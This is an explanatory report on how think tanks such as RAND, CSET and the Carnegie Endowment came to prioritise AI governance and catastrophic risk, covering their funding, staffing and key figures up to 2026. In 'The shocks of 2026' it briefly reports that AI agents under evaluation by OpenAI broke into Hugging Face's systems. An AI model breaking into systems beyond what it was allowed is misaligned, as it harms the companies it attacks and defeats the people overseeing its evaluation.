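# How policy research organisations come to prioritise AI governance and catastrophic risk

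## What is a policy research organisation, and who sets its agenda?

A policy research organisation, or think tank, is a body outside government and ordinary university departments that produces research meant to inform policy. Its staff publish reports, brief officials, testify before legislatures and help draft bills, and many spend part of their careers in government. Older examples include RAND, which by its own account began in 1946 as a research project backed by the US Army Air Forces, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which has studied war and diplomacy for more than a century.

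Since about 2019, several such institutes have taken up AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and practices by which governments, companies and international bodies steer the development and use of AI. Some now treat catastrophic risk from AI as a leading concern. This is the possibility of very large-scale harm through misuse of the technology, loss of control over it, or conflict that it causes. These institutes have changed their agendas, meaning the subjects to which they give money, staff, organisational units and their leaders' attention.

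### Why it matters what institutes study

Governments employ their own researchers, but they also use work from outside. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced how American policy documents cite one another and scientific papers. It used about 2 million documents from the database Overton, covering 231 think tanks and some 100 government organisations between 1998 and September 2021. Government bodies had cited 81,163 documents from think tanks, intergovernmental organisations and other parts of government. The 32,219 that cited at least one scientific publication came most often from think tanks, while those with no reference to science usually came from other government bodies. The difference was especially marked in Congress.

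The same data show a partisan pattern. Congressional committees cite left-leaning institutes more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. Among the institutes, Kim and colleagues found citations within one political camp about five times as common as citations across the divide. This separation grew over the two decades, mainly because left-leaning institutes increasingly cited one another. The separation was weaker where both documents drew on science. In those cases, left and right both turned to institutes that the researchers classed as non-ideological, including RAND, though they did not cite each other much more. If AI follows the same pattern, RAND's work on it has a route to both parties that a partisan institute's work lacks.

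That "if" matters because the evidence is limited. The data end more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, they cover only the United States, and a single reference to a scientific paper is a low bar for calling a document science-based. The researchers report associations and make no claim about causes. Officials may cite a paper to support a decision that has already been made. Still, officials who want technical backing seem to find much of it in what institutes have already written, and they can find little on a subject that no institute has studied.

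### How institutes earn their money

RAND's income comes mainly from contract research. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics. It runs four "federally funded research and development centers", standing bodies that each serve a government sponsor. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the sponsors: the Air Force, the Army, the Department of Homeland Security, and a group made up of the Pentagon's central offices, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defence intelligence agencies. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, places RAND 99th, with revenue of $262.9 million, $171.0 million of it from defence. RAND also does civilian work for the government. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation* gives $55.7 million from the federal health department and related agencies in fiscal 2022, compared with $62.1 million from the Secretary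 of Defense's office and other national security agencies. Gifts and a small endowment pay for the rest of RAND's research, on questions that it says may be too big, too complex or too new for its clients. Research on a subject that no government office has yet asked about would have to be funded this way.

The Carnegie Endowment draws its income from an endowment and grants. Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report* (2024) shows $17.3 million from investments in the year to June 2024, enough to cover about a third of operating expenses, and $54.6 million in contributions. Only $3.2 million of those contributions came without donor restrictions. A restricted grant is usually money that the recipient may spend only on a named project. Founders Pledge, for instance, gave more than $2.5 million for work on preventing catastrophic escalation in a war between the United States and Russia or China.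 But the $3.2 million figure probably understates how much Carnegie can spend as it chooses, because four donors listed in the report only under "General" gave at least $4.1 million between them. Either of two American accounting rules could explain the difference. A gift for use in a later year counts as restricted, and a pledge is counted when the donor makes it, not when the cash arrives.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both in Washington, depend more than Carnegie on project grants and donations, though CSIS's *Our Donors* also mentions endowment gifts and unrestricted support. In the year to September 2023, the largest donors to CNAS were the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, an Air Force office, Schwab Charitable Fund (through which individuals can give without their names appearing) and Open Philanthropy.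 Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has paid for much of the policy research on AI catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy also provided the large grant that Georgetown University used to open its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. A university centre funded this way does not need to sell each study to a client. Its funder settles the broad subject at the start, and the staff then have years of freedom within it. CSET is itself listed as a donor to CNAS, in the $250,000 to $499,999 bracket, so a donor list does not always show where the money originally came from.

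The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, published by Freeman and Cleveland-Stout in January 2025, is the widest count of who funds policy research organisations. They chose 50 prominent institutes from more than 1,000 in the United States and added up the donations these had disclosed from three kinds of donor over five years.

| Source of money | Total, 2019–2023 | Largest givers | Largest recipients |
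|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments and state-owned bodies | over $110m | United Arab Emirates $16.7m, United Kingdom $15.5m, Qatar $9.1m | Atlantic Council $20.8m, Brookings Institution $17.1m, German Marshall Fund $16.1m |
| Large defence companies | over $34.7m | Northrop Grumman $5.6m, Lockheed Martin $2.6m, Mitsubishi $2.1m | Atlantic Council $10.2m, CNAS $6.6m, CSIS $4.1m |
| US government | at least $1.49bn | Department of Defense | RAND, over $1.4bn |

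These totals are minimums. American law does not require institutes to name their donors, 18 of the 50 disclosed almost nothing, and where an institute gave only a range, the researchers used the lower end. The researchers work for the Quincy Institute, which campaigns against what it regards as an overly militarised foreign policy, and they say openly that they chose the categories with that aim in mind. They left out foundations and individuals. This does not matter for a study of arms makers and embassies, but it excludes the donors who have paid for most of the work on AI catastrophe.

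### Who decides

Trustees formally hold the highest authority in a policy research organisation, and their most important decision is usually the choice of its head. In June 2026, Carnegie's board selected Avril Haines, a former US Director of National Intelligence, as Carnegie's eleventh president (Hartley, 2026, *The new president of the Carnegie Endowment is Avril Haines*). Trustees can also hold up a budget or remove a president. They rarely pick research topics, and the trustees' duties listed in RAND's *Leadership* concern mission, resources, legal obligations and fundraising. However, a wealthy trustee can influence the choice of topics by funding work on them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Denning, the vice chair of its board, and Roberta Denning paid for the start of its climate programme in 2022.

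The head of a policy research organisation appoints programme directors, opens and closes units, and allocates unrestricted funds. Restricted funding limits the head's control over the budget. At RAND, four of the seven listed research divisions each house a government-sponsored centre, and the president cannot move the Air Force's money from logistics to another field. A discretionary gift therefore matters more than its share of the budget suggests, because the head can use it to hire two or three people in a new field and show results before asking anyone else to pay. The head can also turn down a gift or let a programme lapse when its director leaves.

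Directors hire the scholars and write most of the grant applications. A director who recruits a specialist in AI gets work on AI for as long as that person stays. Giving the post to an expert on the Baltic instead rules out that work, even if the director never argues against it. Scholars then choose their topics within the field the institute hired them for. Any of them can start with a commentary or a seminar, but a survey, a laboratory test or a series of meetings abroad needs a budget. Senior scholars can still block a priority, because a president who announces one they think foolish will get few good papers about it.

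Funders and government clients come last in the formal order of who sets the agenda, but they often act before anyone else. They can refuse a proposal, invite one, or commission a study. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a private report on whether the United Arab Emirates should join an agreement that restricts trade in missiles and drones, and its chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal to check that it was what he wanted. The Quincy Institute considers such arrangements rare and thinks subtler filtering is much more common. It cites research by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who concluded from interviews that generous funders affect "which questions are asked and which expert milieus are enabled to thrive." Foundations may intervene less than embassies. Barry Pavel, then a programme head at the Atlantic Council, said that foundations gave opinions on draft papers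 less than government and corporate partners did.

Refusals are also the hardest part of the chain to observe, because a scholar who expects a funder to say no does not apply, and so leaves no record.

### How to tell that an agenda has moved

Five signs are visible from outside: money, staff, new units, publications and the public statements of leaders. None is safe by itself.

An organisation's reported income can jump because of how it keeps its accounts. The Stimson Center records a multi-year commitment in the year it is promised, according to its *Funding & Finances*, so a three-year grant for AI would look like a surge and then a collapse even if the team did the same amount of work throughout. Staff lists mix full-time researchers with non-resident fellows who may write twice a year, and a long-serving employee with a new job title looks like a new hire. A new unit can also be an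 old one renamed, for example if "cybersecurity" becomes "technology and security" but the same six people keep writing about the same topics.

Publications are easy to count but hard to interpret, because they lag behind hiring by a year or more and a search for "artificial intelligence" will return papers on drones, chip exports and jobs along with the few on loss of control. Leaders' statements appear soonest and take the least effort to produce. Donors also read the president's letter in an annual report, so the letter may highlight what the institute would like to raise money for.

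One way to tell whether an institute has prioritised AI is to check whether its other work shrank. An institute that adds ten AI researchers with new money from a new donor has grown, but it has not ranked AI above its existing work. If it moves its own unrestricted money to AI, or fills the next vacancy in nuclear policy with someone who works on AI, its leaders have chosen AI over another subject. Few institutes publish enough detail for an outsider to see such choices directly.

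### Three explanations for a shift

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health and transport. Kingdon wanted to know why a subject that specialists had discussed for years suddenly became urgent. He described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that mostly develop separately. Occasionally an event or a change of government opens a policy window, a short period in which policymakers are receptive to ideas prepared earlier, and a persistent advocate joins the streams before it closes. Kingdon wrote about governments, but if his account also applies to institutes, their work on AI should increase soon after a shock such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and decline once politicians turn to other subjects. The increase should be largest at institutes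 that already had people and proposals. Every institute in Washington experienced the same events, however, so the policy window alone cannot explain why one took up AI and another did not.

Dependence on funders may help explain how institutes choose their subjects. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations survive by obtaining resources from others, who gain power over them in proportion to how vital the resource is, how freely the supplier can give or withhold it, and how few alternatives exist. Managers respond by complying, finding more suppliers, or bringing a supplier onto the board. If this holds for policy institutes, their work on AI should follow the grants, go furthest where one donor pays for most of it, and shrink when that donor leaves. An endowment should weaken these effects. The influence of funding is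 hard to isolate because donors also look for people who already agree with them. A grant that arrives just before a series of reports may have changed the scholars' subject, or it may have gone to scholars who had already chosen the subject and only needed money.

In "Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination" (1992), Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a common policy project. He argued that officials turn to such a network when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and that its members gain lasting influence by taking posts inside the institutions they advise. On this account, an institute's agenda depends first on whom it hires. Institutes that recruit from the same circle should begin to use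 the same vocabulary and propose the same remedies, and the work should outlast any single grant. It is debatable whether the specialists on AI catastrophe fit the definition, because Haas required shared tests of validity and AI researchers disagree about what would count as good evidence of the danger.

The three accounts overlap, because one person can belong to the network, advise the foundation and have a proposal ready when the policy window opens. The timing of events can partly distinguish them. Dependence on funders explains less if an institute's scholars were publishing on AI catastrophe before any grant for it, while the network explains less if they started when the grant came and stopped when it ended. The accounts are hardest to separate when a new president, new donors and new staff all arrive within the same year or two.

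## How did the idea of AI catastrophe reach established policy institutes?

### The early centres, 2005 to 2015

The idea that advanced AI might destroy humanity began with a handful of writers and remained outside the policy world for more than a decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent safety researchers say his online essays and fiction helped lead them into the field. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the idea in academic work. In a 2003 paper, he imagined a powerful machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without malice, uses up every resource it can reach, including human beings. He founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute two years later, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought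 the argument to general readers.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who made his fortune with Skype. In 2014 Tallinn also helped the physicist Max Tegmark and others start the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group in the Boston area. These organisations were small and had overlapping supporters, and most academics ignored them. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of academia had dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

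Pueyo (2018), writing from the standpoint of environmental economics in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, pointed out another obstacle. Writers on superintelligence treated the danger as the technical problem of giving a machine the right goals, and mostly ignored politics. A defence analyst who read them would have found little that a ministry could act on.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people who feared an AI catastrophe. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) calls the conference a landmark, though Belfield worked at the Cambridge centre and was not a neutral judge. The conference produced a research agenda and an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The letter called for "safe and beneficial" AI, which researchers could endorse without believing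 that AI might cause human extinction. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million.

New organisations appeared quickly. Belfield lists OpenAI (December 2015), Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (August 2016) and the Partnership on AI (September 2016), which grew to include more than 90 companies and non-profits. He also lists groups mainly concerned with bias, such as the Algorithmic Justice League. He says AI researchers contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. In his account, the researchers reached governments directly, through expert groups and open letters, and defence and foreign policy institutes played almost no part.

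Meanwhile, CNAS, an established policy institute, had published a warning in defence terms. *Technology Roulette* (2018), by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued that armed forces racing for technological superiority would lose control of some of what they built.

### Georgetown, 2019

The following January, Open Philanthropy recommended an unusually large grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with Danzig that security officials confused being ahead with being safe. They expected AI progress to bring more frequent demands for government action, and thought the results would depend on how well informed officials were. They stressed the risks of accidents and "emergent effects", such as an arms race or a first strike by a state that expects to lose its weapons if it waits, but did not mention extinction.

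It also published its doubts. Advice on so speculative a subject might come too early to be useful. By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might bring on premature regulation, which Open Philanthropy thought could do harm. And much of the case rested on the first director, Jason Matheny. If he left, the funder would need to reconsider its support. (He left after two years and the support grew.)

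Matheny had experience in both national security and research on catastrophic risk. He had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. CSET's *Jason Matheny* also lists earlier work at Oxford, the World Bank and a centre for biosecurity, and in 2007 he had published a paper called "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction". Open Philanthropy thought he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. That is the central concern of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Parts of the movement treat AI catastrophe as a very high priority.

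The rest of the founding team came mostly from government and included the CIA's former lead analyst of Chinese science and technology, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a former director of cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, was the clearest link with the older network. She had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI.

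In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, from the launch of CSET, Matheny said the centre would spend its first two years on AI because AI would have broad effects on security and officials wanted more analysis than think tanks could supply. He played down science-fiction scenarios, saying current systems were so easy to fool that he expected "digital Flubber" (the bouncing goo of a Disney comedy) sooner than Skynet, the murderous network of the *Terminator* films. One stream of research would compare countries' investment, data and hardware, and another would cover skilled workers, trade policy and the protection of know-how. The third would study how AI interacts with other technologies. It included a question about how rival states could avoid accidents and miscalculation, which was the only part of the programme close to what worried the funder.

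So policymakers in Washington first heard about the AI risks that security officials already had terms for. This does not seem to have been a disguise, because Open Philanthropy had explained its reasons on a public web page, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication. Matheny's description of AI in 2019 as brittle was also accurate.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, held several senior posts there until June 2022, and then became head of RAND. Others from CSET also moved into government, and by August 2021 CSET reported having former staff at the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress.

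The best-documented case is Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) draws on papers from a freedom of information request. Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. In the White House, Buchanan helped design the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

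The newspaper reports a suspected conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in the AI developer Anthropic's first large fundraising round in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan joined the Biden administration. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that such appointees might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

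Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner concedes that ties to CSET do not prove that CSET's donors dictated anyone's opinions.

The documents are good evidence of who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but not that an investor steered the policy. The dates count against that reading, since Matheny had named trade policy and computing hardware among CSET's subjects in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. The case does show how a funder's choice of people can affect government without any instruction from the funder.

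The Examiner's figure for Open Philanthropy's support for CSET, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, is slightly too low. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records $38.92 million over three years, awarded in August 2021. An undated Good Ventures entry records another $8 million, apparently the January 2021 award mentioned in the August entry. With the original $55 million, the total is $101.92 million. The newspaper probably left out the $8 million, since its figure equals the original $55 million plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021. Neither organisation gives a reason for the difference between CSET's $42 million and the foundation's $38.92 million. The total was meant to last until 2025, so CSET had probably not received all of it by the end of 2021.

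One donor still supplied almost all the money, but Buchanan's project had its own funding from a foundation with no part in the Anthropic story. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records $2 million over two years for the CyberAI programme, and CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research* names Buchanan as its principal investigator. The project was, however, part of a centre that Open Philanthropy had created.

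### What 2023 changed

Until late 2022, people who feared AI catastrophe had to persuade officials that there was anything to discuss. Once OpenAI released ChatGPT, anyone could try the technology. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, studies the AI safety community and is critical of it. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that the release, which she considered a marketing stunt, suddenly made sceptics on the fringes of that community very concerned.

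In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading company paused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field. The argument was not new, since Bostrom's book had come out nine years earlier. But a think tank director who would have risked ridicule for talking about extinction in 2019 could now cite the people who built the systems.

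Governments followed within months. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced a summit in June and hosted it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In Washington, Senator Chuck Schumer asked participants in turn at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", or personal estimate of the probability of disaster, as Justin Hendrix recalled in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024).

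Ahmed's comment to Hendrix that nothing substantive had happened at the British summit seems too harsh. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce government institutes for testing advanced models, and both still exist under new names. These institutes are more useful to policy researchers than a declaration because they need technical advice.

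### The shocks of 2026

The events of 2026 resembled the original warnings more closely than anything in 2023. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and again in September. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress.

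If shocks like these change institutes' agendas, some established institute should be opening, expanding or renaming an AI programme. A search up to early October 2026 found no dated example that anyone had linked to these events. The Carnegie Endowment chose its new president in June, before the break-in.

It is too soon to draw strong conclusions from this. Many institutes need more than three months to apply for a grant and hear back, and hiring takes even longer. An institute that already employs AI specialists can also assign them to a new problem without announcing it. Commentaries and testimony would normally come first.

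### The network under study

The clearest attempt to explain how the idea spreads is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Ahmed published with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They started in 2022 by looking at work supported by the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was then putting large sums into the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography in which they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

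Their thesis, in the summary that Princeton CITP issued for a talk on the unfinished work, is that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. The groups share an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. The study names four channels that sustain the community:

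- web forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers and direct them to jobs
- forecasts of how AI will develop
- AI safety research, much of which circulates on forums without peer review
- prize competitions, which reward work on problems the community cares about

Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The researchers argue that this dispersal ensures the community keeps a voice in debates about AI. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community's influence on media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective", and that she and colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down their links with effective altruism.

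This helps to explain where an institute can find recruits who already share a vocabulary, but it explains less well why the institute wants them. None of the four channels runs through a think tank, and CSET began with an intelligence official and a published grant rather than a forum. The starting point may also have affected the result, since people whom one donor chose to fund are likely to have a lot in common. The evidence for influence on policy is mostly about where members work. Showing that they changed a decision would require comparing it with what officials would have done without them.

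People who work on AI risk have objected to the study on other grounds. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024), Kevin Frazier, a law professor who directs the Center for Law and AI Risk, quotes the study's sentence about dispersal with approval but denies that the community is insular. He finds members in many countries and professions, including people who build AI and would lose money if governments regulated it heavily. He also doubts the community's power, because the call for a moratorium drew headlines but did not slow AI development. His point about power is stronger than his point about insularity, because he defines the community so loosely, including people who have never called themselves members, that he was almost certain to find it diverse.

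How AI safety is defined also matters for Ahmed's argument. She and her colleagues describe AI safety practitioners as people who want to prevent long-term catastrophes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites this as an example of a "Catastrophic Conception" of the field and contrasts it with a broader one that includes accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI. On the broader definition, Ahmed and her colleagues studied one well-funded faction of the field.

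Other insiders largely accept that the field is insular but dispute the cause. Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, they answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. On this account, the separation came from haste and years of academic indifference. Whatever the cause, ideas that circulate among friends get less scrutiny. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts the diagnosis and objects only that Ahmed and her colleagues set no standards for research. It proposes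 a code of disclosure and verification to fill that gap.

### What was ready before 2023

In Kingdon's account of policy windows, a shock helps those who already have people and proposals in place. CSET fits this account well. By August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it had over 50 full-time staff and more than 120 reports. Open Philanthropy had said in 2019 that it expected officials to want more advice, so its grant was in effect a bet that a policy window would open. In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, called the first funding "basically a risk".

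The alarm of 2023 cannot explain the chip controls, the best-known policy that anyone from CSET helped to shape. The Commerce Department issued them in October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Rivalry with China had already created a different opportunity to change policy.

In 2020, Belfield tried to predict the network's prospects by asking when experts tend to persuade governments. The favourable conditions he found included an uncertain and prominent issue, access to decision-makers, and a debate at an early stage. He expected the "window of influence" to narrow as the novelty faded and the terms of the debate became settled. Instead, it widened considerably within three years because of jumps in what AI could do, which Belfield had noted might keep raising new policy problems.

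Rules for the most advanced models were much less developed. The March 2023 letter called for a pause without working out how to enforce one, and the May statement proposed no remedy. Britain organised the Bletchley summit in about five months. Open Philanthropy had partly foreseen this, writing in 2019 that it was hard to predict which details would make government action helpful or harmful. CSET's strengths were in chips, talent and China, though Tim Rudner and Helen Toner had written a series of primers for it in 2021, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Institutes without even that much had to look for specialists in 2023, when others were looking too, and many of the people who had spent years on the subject came from the network that Ahmed and her colleagues describe.

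## How did the Carnegie Endowment come to work on AI risk?

Carnegie was already studying technology when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became its president in 2021. In 2017 three of its scholars proposed that governments agree not to tamper with the data that banks depend on, and in 2019 Steven Feldstein published a Carnegie study of governments that used AI for surveillance. Both projects dealt with harm people do with computers, not the loss of control over AI.

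The Asia Program had also begun to expand its work on technology about two years before Cuéllar arrived. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that the programme had added four technology scholars in five years. Kenji Kushida worked on Japanese start-ups, Elina Noor on digital technology in Southeast Asia, and Michael Nelson on South Korea and Taiwan. The fourth, Matt Sheehan, studied AI in China, and his work later received AI funding from Open Philanthropy.

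Open Philanthropy had funded Carnegie before, to study Chinese and Indian views on the biological risks of new biotechnology. An undated Good Ventures entry records the grant as $613,380 over three years. The grant probably predates Cuéllar's arrival, because the entry uses the funder's old name, the Open Philanthropy Project, and places Carnegie's China centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Carnegie has since registered that centre in Singapore. Open Philanthropy seems to have chosen Carnegie because it had staff in Beijing and Delhi who could find out how far officials there had thought about the problem.

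### Small grants in a large budget

In March 2022, within months of Cuéllar's arrival and before the release of ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy recommended a restricted grant of $597,717 over two years for a project led by Sheehan on international AI governance. Open Philanthropy classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) records another $443,732 over two years, awarded in April 2025 after a request for proposals, for Sheehan's research on international AI governance and frontier AI companies.

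Carnegie reported operating revenue of $74,313,752 and operating expenses of $49,865,561 for the year to June 2024. Dividing each grant by two gives a yearly amount to compare with these figures.

| Grant for Sheehan's project | Per year | Share of yearly revenue | Share of yearly expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022, $597,717 | $298,859 | 0.40% | 0.60% |
| April 2025, $443,732 | $221,866 | 0.30% | 0.44% |

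Expenses are a better measure than revenue, which includes multi-year pledges. The comparison is still rough because these accounts overlap with only the 2022 grant, but no plausible correction would make either grant large relative to Carnegie's spending. The grants mattered much more to Sheehan, because $299,000 a year can probably pay for a scholar and some help.

Other donors also gave money for AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $1 million, almost as much as the two Open Philanthropy grants combined, and the Tides Foundation gave between $1 million and $2 million to the technology programme. Google also supported that programme, as did OpenAI, which gave between $100,000 and $250,000. Carnegie says it does not let donors approve drafts or influence findings.

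The report does not list Open Philanthropy among the donors who gave Carnegie cash that year, probably because it had already paid the 2022 grant in full. It lists three organisations close to effective altruism, all of which supported the nuclear programme. Founders Pledge gave the $2.5 million already mentioned, Effective Ventures more than $200,000, and Longview Philanthropy between $100,000 and $250,000. Most of the money that the movement's institutions gave Carnegie in 2023–24 therefore went to preventing nuclear war.

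Foundations outside the movement had other interests in AI. The Packard Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* lists five grants since 2023, totalling $2,625,000. The one grant on AI, for $200,000, pays for research on how the technology might affect democracy.

### Holden Karnofsky's nine months

In April 2024 Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, which he had co-founded and run, to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. He said publicly that he no longer did much grantmaking, but that people were unsure whether he still had a say in who got money, and he wanted to get away from the power that comes with giving it. His marriage to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made the confusion more awkward. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

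Carnegie appealed to Karnofsky because its network was well outside his own. He wanted to discuss AI risk with people who knew international affairs, and he thought the subject needed to involve a wider range of people. He said that Cuéllar advocated taking seriously the AI risks that Karnofsky considered biggest. He also said that Carnegie was looking to give AI risk more attention, that its leaders were enthusiastic about his work, and that several of its scholars, including Sheehan, were already working on the subject.

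Karnofsky's account is the most direct testimony linking Carnegie's president, Cuéllar, to concern about AI catastrophe. But Karnofsky was explaining why he had chosen to work there, so he had good reason to speak well of his hosts, and his account doesn't establish how Cuéllar himself ranked the risks. Still, Karnofsky had spent years deciding which organisations to fund and had other places to go, so he is unlikely to have chosen an institute whose president didn't take the subject seriously.

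Karnofsky brought his work on AI risk with him to Carnegie, and said he had already been doing it for about a year. He planned to ask which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to detect them early, and what protections, such as strong information security, a developer would need to handle them safely. This work led to his writing on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises specified protections, or a pause, if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, as an example of the voluntary commitments he wrote about at Carnegie.

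In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on that same policy. The company did not announce the hiring. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported it in *Fortune* a month later, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. This is relevant to his Carnegie papers, which concerned those companies.

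Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to Sheehan came three months after Karnofsky left Carnegie, so it cannot have been payment for his stay. His presence may have made Carnegie better known to Open Philanthropy's staff, but they had backed Sheehan two years before Karnofsky arrived.

### The California office and the AI staff

Karnofsky belonged to Carnegie California, which opened in Palo Alto under Cuéllar with Ian Klaus as founding director. The office gave Carnegie a base near the AI companies, though AI was only part of its work. It also surveyed Californians on world affairs, helped Los Angeles with a strategy for trade with Africa, and supported a state platform where citizens could deliberate on policy. In 2024 it held workshops on AI for officials from California, Colorado, Maryland and Utah, covering bias, misinformation, automation, and the effects of AI on public services and state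 economies.

A few people in Washington have done most of Carnegie's writing on frontier AI. Scott Singer, a fellow in the technology programme, works on AI governance with a focus on China. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, another fellow, covers emerging technology and national security. Sheehan remains on the staff. Jon Bateman, who co-wrote Carnegie's 2024 report on countering disinformation, has since worked with Singer on frontier AI.

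*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which Cuéllar wrote with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and other colleagues, warned that the AI community might split between people who want no rules and people who want too many. By the autumn of 2026 Carnegie had also published *Trust but Verify*, a report by about a dozen authors on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, and an article by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang on Chinese reactions to calls for an AI slowdown. Another article, by Jane Munga, covered competition between American and Chinese AI models in Africa, where price and access are what matter to developers.

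Much of this output would fit in an ordinary foreign policy programme, as would Carnegie's unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts and its work on a permanent home at the United Nations for scientific assessments of AI. This work covers catastrophic risk, usually alongside other subjects.

### The governor's request

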